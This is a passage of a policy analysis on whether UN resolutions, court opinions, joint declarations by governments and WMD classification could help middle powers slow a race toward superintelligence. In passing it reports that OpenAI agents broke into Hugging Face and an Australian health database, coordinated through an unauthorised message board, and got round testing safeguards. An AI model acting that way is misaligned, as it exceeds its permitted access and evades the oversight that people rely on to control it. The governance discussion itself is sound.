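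A less famous precedent, the 1951 embargo, may be more useful for AI. In May of that year the Assembly recommended that all states stop shipping arms and strategic materials to China and North Korea, whose troops were fighting UN forces. Middle powers could try the same with chips and chip-making machines. They would put a draft resolution on a dangerous AI project to the Council and, once it was vetoed, ask the Assembly to recommend that suppliers stop supplying the project. The Dutch government would find it easier to halt ASML's exports with a hundred states behind it than alone. But the United States pushed for the 1951 embargo, and its allies joined. An embargo against the United States would have no sponsor as powerful, and a recommendation would neither compensate the Netherlands for lost sales nor protect it from retaliation.

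### The Irish resolution of 1961

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, began a campaign at the UN in 1958 to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. He withdrew his first draft resolution for lack of support, then submitted a new version each year. The Soviet Union abstained in 1959 and the United States in 1960. In December 1961 the General Assembly adopted his text unanimously.

The resolution asked governments to seek a treaty in which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to transfer them to others or share the information needed to make them, and all other states would promise in return not to make or acquire them. These promises became the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

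Nearly every country has since joined the treaty. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But China tested its first bomb less than three years after the Assembly's vote, and India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. The five nuclear powers it recognises kept their arsenals. How much the resolution contributed is also unclear, since the superpowers spent years negotiating the terms and had their own reasons to want few nuclear rivals.

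For those reasons, the Irish resolution is a poor guide to superintelligence. Aiken asked Washington and Moscow to preserve their lead, but a resolution against superintelligence would ask Washington and Beijing to give theirs up. The closest AI equivalent would be a promise by everyone else not to build frontier models. The superpowers might gladly accept that, but it would leave middle powers more dependent than before. A more attractive bargain would have to start from something both superpowers fear, such as losing control of their own systems or seeing terrorists use them.

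Time is another problem. Aiken's campaign took ten years to produce a treaty that states could sign, even though the two leading nuclear powers supported it for most of that period.

### Asking the International Court of Justice

The Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, for an advisory opinion on a legal question. No state can veto the request, and the Court does not need the consent of the states whose conduct it examines. The opinion is not binding, but it carries great authority on what binding law already requires.

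In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The request passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The Court replied in July 1996 that no rule banned nuclear weapons in all circumstances, but that using them would generally violate the laws of war. It said it could not determine whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that conclusion, and it passed on the president's casting vote. All fourteen agreed that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to complete those negotiations.

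No nuclear state disarmed as a result, and the nuclear powers have never opened joint talks on abolition. When the Marshall Islands sued over this duty in 2014, the Court dismissed the cases without deciding whether anyone had breached it. Campaigners did gain a legal argument, which they used in campaigning for the 2017 ban treaty. The Assembly still votes every year on a follow-up to the opinion. In 2025 the result was 127 to 35, with 16 abstentions, according to a disarmament group's record, Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

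The opinion on climate change went further. Law students in the Pacific had the idea in 2019, Vanuatu's government took it up, and the Assembly requested the opinion by consensus in March 2023. In July 2025 the Court found unanimously that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this duty binds even states outside the climate treaties. A government can breach it by failing to regulate private companies, and may then owe reparations to the states it has harmed. Lawyers now cite the opinion in lawsuits against governments. However, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025, and the United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

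A group of states could seek a similar opinion on what a government owes its neighbours when a company on its territory builds AI systems that may escape human control. The climate opinion would help them, because it ties a state's duty to prevent cross-border harm to its regulation of private firms. Evidence would be harder to provide, because scientists still disagree about whether and when superintelligence is possible, whereas the judges in the climate case could rely on decades of reports by the UN's climate panel. The Court took about 19 months to answer the nuclear request and 28 months to answer the climate one, so if the Assembly sent a question in early 2027, the answer might come in 2028 or 2029. Middle powers that expect the race to be over by then should not make this their main plan.

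### The UN's AI resolutions and institutions

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. The resolution encouraged safe and trustworthy AI that would help countries develop. In July, China proposed one on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, partly because the resolutions left out military uses and put no duties on developers.

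In August 2025 the Assembly created two permanent institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence for all governments but do not recommend particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss what to do. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Panel presented a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the report as covering human rights violations, rising harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.

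Neither institution can inspect a laboratory or order a company to stop. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped create them, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review their mandates only in 2027 or 2028, when the institutions might gain "more teeth".

Agreement has also become harder to reach. In late November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The draft affirmed that the UN should bring countries together to discuss civilian AI, which few governments dispute. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to shape a separate UN process in advance. Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted no, while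 Mexico voted yes. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

This vote shows that middle powers can agree on the substance of a resolution and still divide over who proposed it and which forum it favours. The same could happen with a resolution on superintelligence. The Russian draft won 58% of the votes cast, so it would have failed if the Assembly had required a two-thirds majority.

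### The votes on military AI

The Assembly has been bolder about weapons. In 2025 the First Committee approved three resolutions on military AI, and the full Assembly adopted them in December. Reaching Critical Will records these results, given as votes for, against and abstaining:

| 2025 resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | Opponents in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | United States, Russia and three others |
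| AI in the military domain | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi |
| AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi |

Who voted against the resolutions matters more than the size of the majorities. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists every permanent member of the Security Council except China among those who voted against the text on nuclear command. The four had little quarrel with the principle that humans should control nuclear launches, but they did not want the Assembly to demand it of them. Britain, France and the United States had already promised to keep humans in control, and Biden had agreed on this with Xi Jinping, China's president, in November 2024. The 44 abstentions suggest that many other states did not want to choose between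 the sponsors and the nuclear powers. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, argues that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the resolution can achieve.

The United States voted for a UN resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The 2025 text mostly set up a three-day meeting and encouraged states to study the risks, but American diplomats said it risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. Since the United States opposed even this resolution on those grounds, it would almost certainly oppose a ban.

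### What four years of votes did for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are the best available test of whether Assembly votes have any effect, because the Assembly has returned to the subject every year since 2023. The long-running talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

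In 2023 the First Committee voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations, Russia and India were among the opponents, China abstained, and the United States did neither. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reported that the committee voted 161 to 3 in 2024 for talks in New York that would include all states for the first time. The following May, 96 states attended the talks.

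The 2025 resolution then asked for less. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticizes the sponsors for only urging the treaty's parties to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", instead of ordering another round of talks. But at the expert talks in September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to start negotiating on the existing draft. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for the next resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

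The decisive meeting was the treaty's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a binding agreement, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. Instead, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", while campaigners said the mandate had lost its substance.

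*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) explains how the consensus rule shaped the outcome. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the conference never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally all week. During overnight talks, delegates dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. They also chose "elaborate" over "negotiate". Any resulting text will again need consensus.

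After four years of lopsided votes, middle powers have a draft that many of them would sign, but negotiations have not started. They could negotiate elsewhere, as Norway did in 2007 after the same consensus rule had stalled work on cluster bombs. Within two years, a group of willing states had signed a ban. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states keenest on binding rules are increasingly prepared to do the same for autonomous weapons if the talks stay blocked. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster bomb treaty and would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons.

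### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

On 23 September 2026, two days after a joint call by national leaders, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France called the meeting as holder of the Council's rotating presidency, and its foreign minister chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France reasoned that AI threatens peace because it gives more people access to expertise that can serve cyber, biological or chemical attacks. France concluded that AI therefore falls within the Council's responsibilities even when no army is using it.

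Recent events had made the argument easier to make. Around the opening of the Assembly's session, the Scientific Panel published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face, describing how the OpenAI agents behind it had worked as a swarm and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics. Loss of control had been a mostly theoretical subject for diplomats, but now a middle power could report that a foreign company's AI had entered its own systems.

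The brief may be the most practical thing the UN's new institutions have produced. It gave ministers an account of the incident that did not come from OpenAI or the US government. Few middle powers could have produced such an analysis alone. However, the Panel has no power to demand a company's records.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had rejected there all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. This is settled policy in the Trump administration, which sees AI as a race the United States should win. The administration will still discuss safety with a rival that can match it, as the Center on International Cooperation notes that Washington had made a narrow deal with Beijing on AI incidents, but it resists giving other countries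 a say.

China took the opposite position. It has argued for years that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, which wins it support among developing countries that feel excluded. China risks little by arguing this, because its veto protects it from any binding decision and a UN process that slowed American companies would help Chinese ones catch up. It abstained in 2023 on autonomous weapons, where it has more at stake. Middle powers should treat Chinese support as useful but untested until China accepts a text that would limit a Chinese laboratory.

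The meeting was a briefing, so it ended without a vote. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres returned to the Council with proposals on 24 November. He wants governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. Over time, he wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight that extends to the companies. He compared this with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where governments hold manufacturers to account.

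Common evaluation methods are the most promising of these ideas. Governments cannot enforce a limit on AI until they agree how to measure what a system can do, and experts can work on that before anyone accepts a limit. Oversight of companies would need the consent of the governments that host them, and the United States refused in September. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push for these ideas.

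### Can the superpowers simply ignore a vote?

Nighat Dad, a former member of the Scientific Panel, put the main objection to Stokel-Walker: only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow the race down. If 190 states condemn superintelligence and two carry on, the danger remains almost as great. A promise by Kenya or Belgium not to build superintelligence achieves very little, because neither was going to build it. Nuclear proliferation is different, because each country that gave up the bomb after 1968 made nuclear war somewhat less likely, even though others kept theirs.

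Supporters of the UN route reply that votes have indirect effects. Repeated resolutions can create an expectation that governments will support a proposal, so those that reject it have to explain why. Votes also show sponsors which governments might join a coalition, and resolutions can give negotiators a formal mandate to write a treaty.

The record best supports the claim about coalitions. Aiken used each year's vote to find out what the abstainers wanted, then rewrote his draft to reflect it. The votes on autonomous weapons helped identify the states that would now negotiate without Russia. Resolutions can also create mandates, but the states that vote for a mandate are usually not the ones whose behaviour it is meant to change. A majority could open a conference on superintelligence next year and finish a treaty in two years, even if neither superpower attended.

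The evidence on norms is mixed. The American reversal in 2025 shows how quickly a government can abandon a position it has voted for. But the United States also votes against these texts, explains its objections and sends a senior official to the Council, which it would probably not do if it thought resolutions had no effect. A norm might also be easier to establish before superintelligence exists, because no army or industry depends on it yet.

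Much depends on whether some people inside the leading countries want to slow down, because a resolution would let them point to other governments that were ready to cooperate. There are signs that some do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in 2026 for developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and outside oversight catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, though without details. Oweke complains that the companies have called for governments to unite on AI safety but have not taken part meaningfully when the UN discusses it. He expects no material change in the short run, and thinks that persuading Washington to invest in the UN will be "an extremely uphill task".

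A modest resolution could still be worthwhile. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the UN should focus on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, so that each country doesn't have to build its own system. The Assembly could ask the Panel to investigate serious incidents and ask governments to report them within a fixed time. American companies could decline to help, but Australia and the other countries whose systems the agents enter could contribute their own logs without anyone's permission.

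## Joint declarations by groups of governments

A group of governments can issue its own declaration to avoid the consensus rule that stalled the talks on autonomous weapons. A few leaders agree on a short text, call colleagues who might support it, and publish it with the signatures they have collected. Governments that dislike the text can decline to sign, but they can't block it. Because the declaration isn't binding, a prime minister can sign it within days, but a successor can also quickly abandon it.

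Sponsors may use a declaration to set the agenda for later meetings by giving them a text to start from. They may also use it to involve companies, which have no vote at the United Nations but can sign one alongside governments. However, sponsors learn less from a declaration than from a vote. The General Assembly records which governments voted no and which abstained, whereas a government that has not signed a declaration may oppose it, be undecided, or be drafting its own.

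### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre was in contact with colleagues abroad by 16 September 2026, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). An Anthropic researcher had publicly warned about the speed of AI development the week before. Støre said that if the heads of three arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. Five days later, he and Finnish president Alexander Stubb published a joint statement as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly.

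The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is about a page long. The leaders point to AI systems that recently got round testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
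2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (ways for states to check that others are keeping an agreement), and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

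The first demand should be addressed to governments instead of companies. Companies can promise to test their models, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and few of the signatories have done so. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions in July and found that only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

The third demand contains a weak form of what campaigners call a red line, an agreed threshold in AI development that triggers a stated response. The only response here is a meeting, and the leaders don't say which capabilities would trigger it or who would measure them. A standing arrangement to meet could still be useful, because governments would not have to negotiate one during a crisis.

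Twenty-two leaders signed the statement at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland and Moldova. The others are Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kenya and South Africa. The statement stayed open to other leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined, or the count may include Finland twice, because its president and prime minister both signed.

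The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. France's absence, which Le Monde Informatique mentioned in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, was odd because President Emmanuel Macron argued for stronger controls at the UN that same week. Taiwan and South Korea did not sign either, so the signatories included none of the main producers of advanced chips and memory. They did include the Netherlands and Germany, the two countries behind the most advanced lithography machines, but the signatories did not threaten to withhold anything.

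The Call had some success in setting an agenda. The Paris declaration seven weeks later names it as part of the groundwork. The Call probably did little to bring about the Security Council meeting held two days after its launch, since France, which had not signed, convened that meeting.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments among the original signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil-society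 groups also signed, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Under the first of three commitments, governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on AI that escapes human control. The signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. This would be valuable to most middle powers, which can't test frontier models on their own.

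Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build mechanisms to shut models down, even during training and internal use. The Call asked only for testing before release. The EU's AI Act may not cover incidents during tests, such as the summer's break-ins, a possible gap that the Paris text fills on paper. The signatories include OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July.

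The promises are weaker where keeping them would burden developers most. The signatories will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a few outsiders test its models could argue that it doesn't need to change anything. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, but don't specify which country's authorities. If they mean those of a developer's home country, the US government, which did not sign, would set the standards for OpenAI and Anthropic.

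The third commitment is to share information about serious incidents and build early warning systems. The signatories promise confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. But they agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google, Meta and China did not sign. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer signed either. Google's absence is the most damaging, because Google DeepMind is one of the few companies that compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of the companies that signed make specialised products, such as images or video avatars, and have little to do with superintelligence.

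By the next morning, the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments. Sakana AI was no longer listed, which left nine companies. The Dutch copy and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy omits it. A treaty, by contrast, would have a single authentic text and an official list of its parties.

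### What changed between September and November

| | Call, 21 September | Paris, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments at launch | 20, plus the European Commission | 6, rising to 9 within a day |
| Companies | None | 10 at signing |
| Testing | Mandatory before release | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Information sharing, with a new mechanism to be explored |
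| New international institution | UN members should explore one | Not included |
| Shutdown | Not included | Developers promise shutdown mechanisms |
| Legal force | None | None |

Only five of the Call's 20 countries were on the Dutch list of Paris signatories. Germany, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among those missing. The European Commission, the only signatory of the Call that can already fine developers under a law on general-purpose AI, was also missing. But France, Japan and the United Kingdom, three of the important states that had not signed the Call in September, did sign the Paris text.

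The change in wording is harder to judge. The Call is firmer about what ought to happen, but it mostly makes demands of other people, which is easy. In Paris two leading developers made promises about their own conduct. A journalist or a parliamentary committee can now ask Altman and Amodei whether they have kept those promises, though they are vague enough that both could probably say yes. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk, although the signatories agree to measure dangers together.

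There has been a little follow-up. On 12 November British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their AI safety bodies plan to share methods for testing models, and the two governments will look for ways their international initiatives can reinforce each other. The ministers specify that the statement creates no legal rights or obligations. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so Burnham would have to persuade both governments, which Støre and Macron could leave out.

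### The Future of Life Institute's response

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed the Call but wanted much more. In the institute's reply, *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) praised heads of state for recognising that companies can't manage the risks alone, and asked for independent and binding oversight. He wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, until researchers know how to make it safe. He also called for investment in hardware verification technology, which could support a future agreement that includes both the United States and China.

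Four days earlier, the institute had set out a longer list in response to that week's speeches and declarations. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives in serious cases. He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, and for companies that fail basic safety requirements to be excluded from national markets.

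A middle power could do some of this alone. Canada could require a licence for models sold to Canadians, make developers pay for damage in Canada, and ban those that refuse. Restricting market access would invite retaliation, and losing such a small market would have little effect on a developer's plans. Recursive self-improvement is much harder to regulate this way, because it happens inside a company's data centres, often months before there is a product to license. The request to invest in verification may be the most practical, since countries that make chips and chip-making equipment could start the research without American or Chinese consent.

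Brakel also warned governments not to give AI companies a liability shield, but the Paris text would allow one. In it, policy makers recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, both to protect victims and to give companies "legal certainty for their economic development". A parliament could meet those terms with strict liability or with a cap on what companies have to pay.

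On launch day, an interviewer had already put a blunter version of the institute's complaint to Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, by asking him what a call changes (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). He accepted that the question was fair, but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it has, because a few companies in a few countries control frontier research. That is a good reason to sign a declaration, but it doesn't explain why so few of the signatories have made testing mandatory at home.

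### Fears of slower progress and exclusion

Other critics think governments are already too eager to regulate. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, dozens of states including China and India signed a statement promising open, inclusive and ethical AI. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Britain refused because of concerns about national security and "global governance", while JD Vance, the US vice president, warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Britain signed the Call in Paris 21 months later, but that same week Donald Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI.

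Norway shares some of this worry. In October, while the government was working on a national strategy for AI safety, Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* on how hard it is to know how much to regulate a technology, and on the risk of falling even further behind. A country with no frontier developer has less to lose than the United States from rules on frontier development, but its hospitals and businesses would still have to wait for a model if testing delayed it.

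Neither Støre nor Stubb proposes a halt in the launch statement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Støre expects AI to strengthen the economy, speed up science and improve public services, and says that only the most advanced models need to develop at a pace that keeps them under control. Stubb describes a choice between competing, cooperating and withdrawing, and chooses cooperation.

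Poorer countries worry instead that safety rules could keep the technology in the hands of the rich. The Call says that stronger oversight should not leave some countries further behind in sharing AI's benefits, and Kenya and South Africa signed it on those terms. The risk would be greater under the institute's licensing plan. Many developers in poorer countries rely on free open-weight models, and a company that had to guarantee a model's safety before release might stop giving it away, because users can remove the safeguards. The developers who signed in Paris acknowledge that danger but want to preserve the benefits of open models for research and innovation.

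Neither declaration commits money to widening access. Kenya would need computing power and trained staff to evaluate a frontier model on its own, and neither declaration specifies who would pay for them.

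## Treating superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction

The declarations of autumn 2026 would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. A more ambitious idea is to classify superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), a category with its own treaties, inspectors and export controls. The UN's definition of WMD allows for weapons not yet invented. A middle power could therefore argue that governments accepted the principle decades ago and only have to apply it to superintelligence.

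### The definition and its clause on future weapons

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for an end to atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". The UN General Assembly repeated those words in its first resolution, passed in London on 24 January 1946, which created a commission on atomic energy. The United States proposed to the commission that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

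The definition of WMD came from a separate UN commission on conventional arms, which needed to know which weapons were outside its remit. In August 1948 it defined WMD as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the others on the list. The General Assembly endorsed this wording in 1977.

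To count as a WMD, a new invention must therefore be a weapon and be about as destructive as the weapons already listed. In 78 years no government has persuaded the UN that anything new meets both conditions. The Soviet Union tried hardest, campaigning unsuccessfully from 1975 for a treaty against all new types of WMD. Its diplomats suggested candidates such as beam weapons and infrasound. Western governments preferred to ban particular weapons once someone had identified them, because inspectors can't check a ban on something unspecified.

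Belarus inherited the subject and has sponsored a General Assembly resolution on new types of WMD since 1996, according to Belskaya (2026) in *Statement by Permanent Representative of Belarus L.Belskaya at Plenary Meeting*. She says Belarus would like a universal treaty that bans such weapons before anyone can produce them. Belarus brings the resolution back every three years. The 2020 version reaffirmed the need to stop such weapons from emerging, and soyuz.by's *UNGA adopts Belarus-initiated resolution to prohibit development of new types of weapons* (2020) describes it as preventive.

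The resolution relies on the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva, to watch for new types of weapon and recommend talks on any it identifies. The Conference decides by consensus and has not produced a treaty since 1996. Belskaya herself regretted that it still can't do its job. If superintelligence ever qualified as such a weapon, any member, including the United States or China, could block the Conference from acting on it.

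When the resolution came up again in 2026, the First Committee approved it at the start of November with 177 votes in favour, according to SB News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, which cites the Belarusian foreign ministry. About 20 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, wrote it with Belarus. The ministry's statement did not mention AI, and Belskaya had not mentioned it in January. It is unclear whether any other delegation raised AI in the 2026 debate.

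The subject came up a year earlier in a slightly different form. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 14th plenary meeting* (2025) records Nepal's concern about the misuse of AI in weapons of mass destruction and, later in the same speech, its call to prevent new types of these weapons. Nepal did not connect the two points. It worried that AI could make existing weapons more dangerous, which was also the reasoning behind the 2025 resolution on nuclear command.

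The Assembly has kept autonomous weapons separate from WMD too. At a session in 2024, it approved one resolution on weapons of mass destruction in outer space and another on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. If governments don't classify machines that select and kill their own targets as WMD, they will probably need a lot of persuading to classify a general-purpose model in a commercial data centre that way.

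Without waiting for Belarus to return to the issue in 2029, a government could propose its own First Committee resolution affirming that AI above a stated level of capability falls within the 1948 definition. China would face an awkward choice over whether to support it, because it has just co-written a text against new weapons of mass destruction.

### Who has proposed WMD status

No government appears to have formally proposed classifying superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction. The idea comes from lawyers, researchers and campaigners, most of whom are only making a comparison. A formal classification would have to come from a body with some authority over the definition, such as the General Assembly or the parties to a treaty. A comparison may change how ministers think about the danger, but it imposes no duties on anyone.

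The lawyer Demetrius Floudas comes closest to a legal proposal. In *Advanced AI should be treated similar to Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an interview by Johannes C., he calls for a treaty that would ban further development for profit and move all research into an international agency. The agency would have unlimited powers of inspection, and the UN Security Council would back it with force if necessary. Even he does not claim that AI already meets the definition of a WMD, and asks only for "similar" treatment. His threshold is anything more capable than the systems that existed at the time of the interview, so it would now cover most of the models that people use at work.

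Floudas expects states to disobey the treaty and continue secret programmes, but he thinks it would at least stop companies and criminals from developing superintelligence and make the remaining developers more cautious. That might not reassure middle powers much, since the two governments best able to run such programmes are the ones they worry about.

Others use the term more loosely. In a report commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI described the risks of advanced AI as "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling", according to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024). Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to limit AI as they have limited weapons of mass destruction, eugenics and environmentally destructive processes, so he is clearly not proposing a legal category. A former British defence secretary who used to consider nuclear war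 the most dangerous threat to humanity now calls for a ban on superintelligence in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*.

Several people who want a complete ban have drafted treaties that borrow from WMD law but do not depend on classifying superintelligence as a WMD, so a state can support them without believing that superintelligence is a weapon. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to limit the computing power that developers may use.

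### The case for classification

The argument for putting superintelligence in the WMD category has three premises:

1. A superintelligence could kill people on the scale of a nuclear weapon.
2. It is a weapon, or governments can regulate it as one.
3. The label would bring controls that states accept.

The first premise is easier to satisfy than it seems, because the 1948 list includes chemical weapons as well as nuclear ones. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945, while Iraq's gas attack on Halabja in 1988 killed about 5,000. A superintelligence might kill more people than either attack by designing a pathogen, disabling the power and water supplies of a large country, or taking over weapons that armies already own.

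Whether superintelligence could do these things depends partly on how it is defined. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines it as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". That makes the first premise true by definition, but someone still has to decide whether a particular system qualifies. No evaluator can run the full test, so they would have to infer the answer from narrower ones, such as whether a model can plan a virology experiment or copy itself to other computers. If superintelligence means AI far better than people at cognitive tasks, the premise needs more support, because an AI's plans for a pathogen can't kill anyone until someone with a laboratory carries them out.

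*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that armies could build AI into weapons, but that AI might do more harm through this kind of research, by discovering cheaper and deadlier ways to cause a catastrophe. If that is right, the clause on future weapons applies better to the weapons AI designs than to the AI itself. The UN could list a new kind of weapon without deciding how to classify the AI that designed it.

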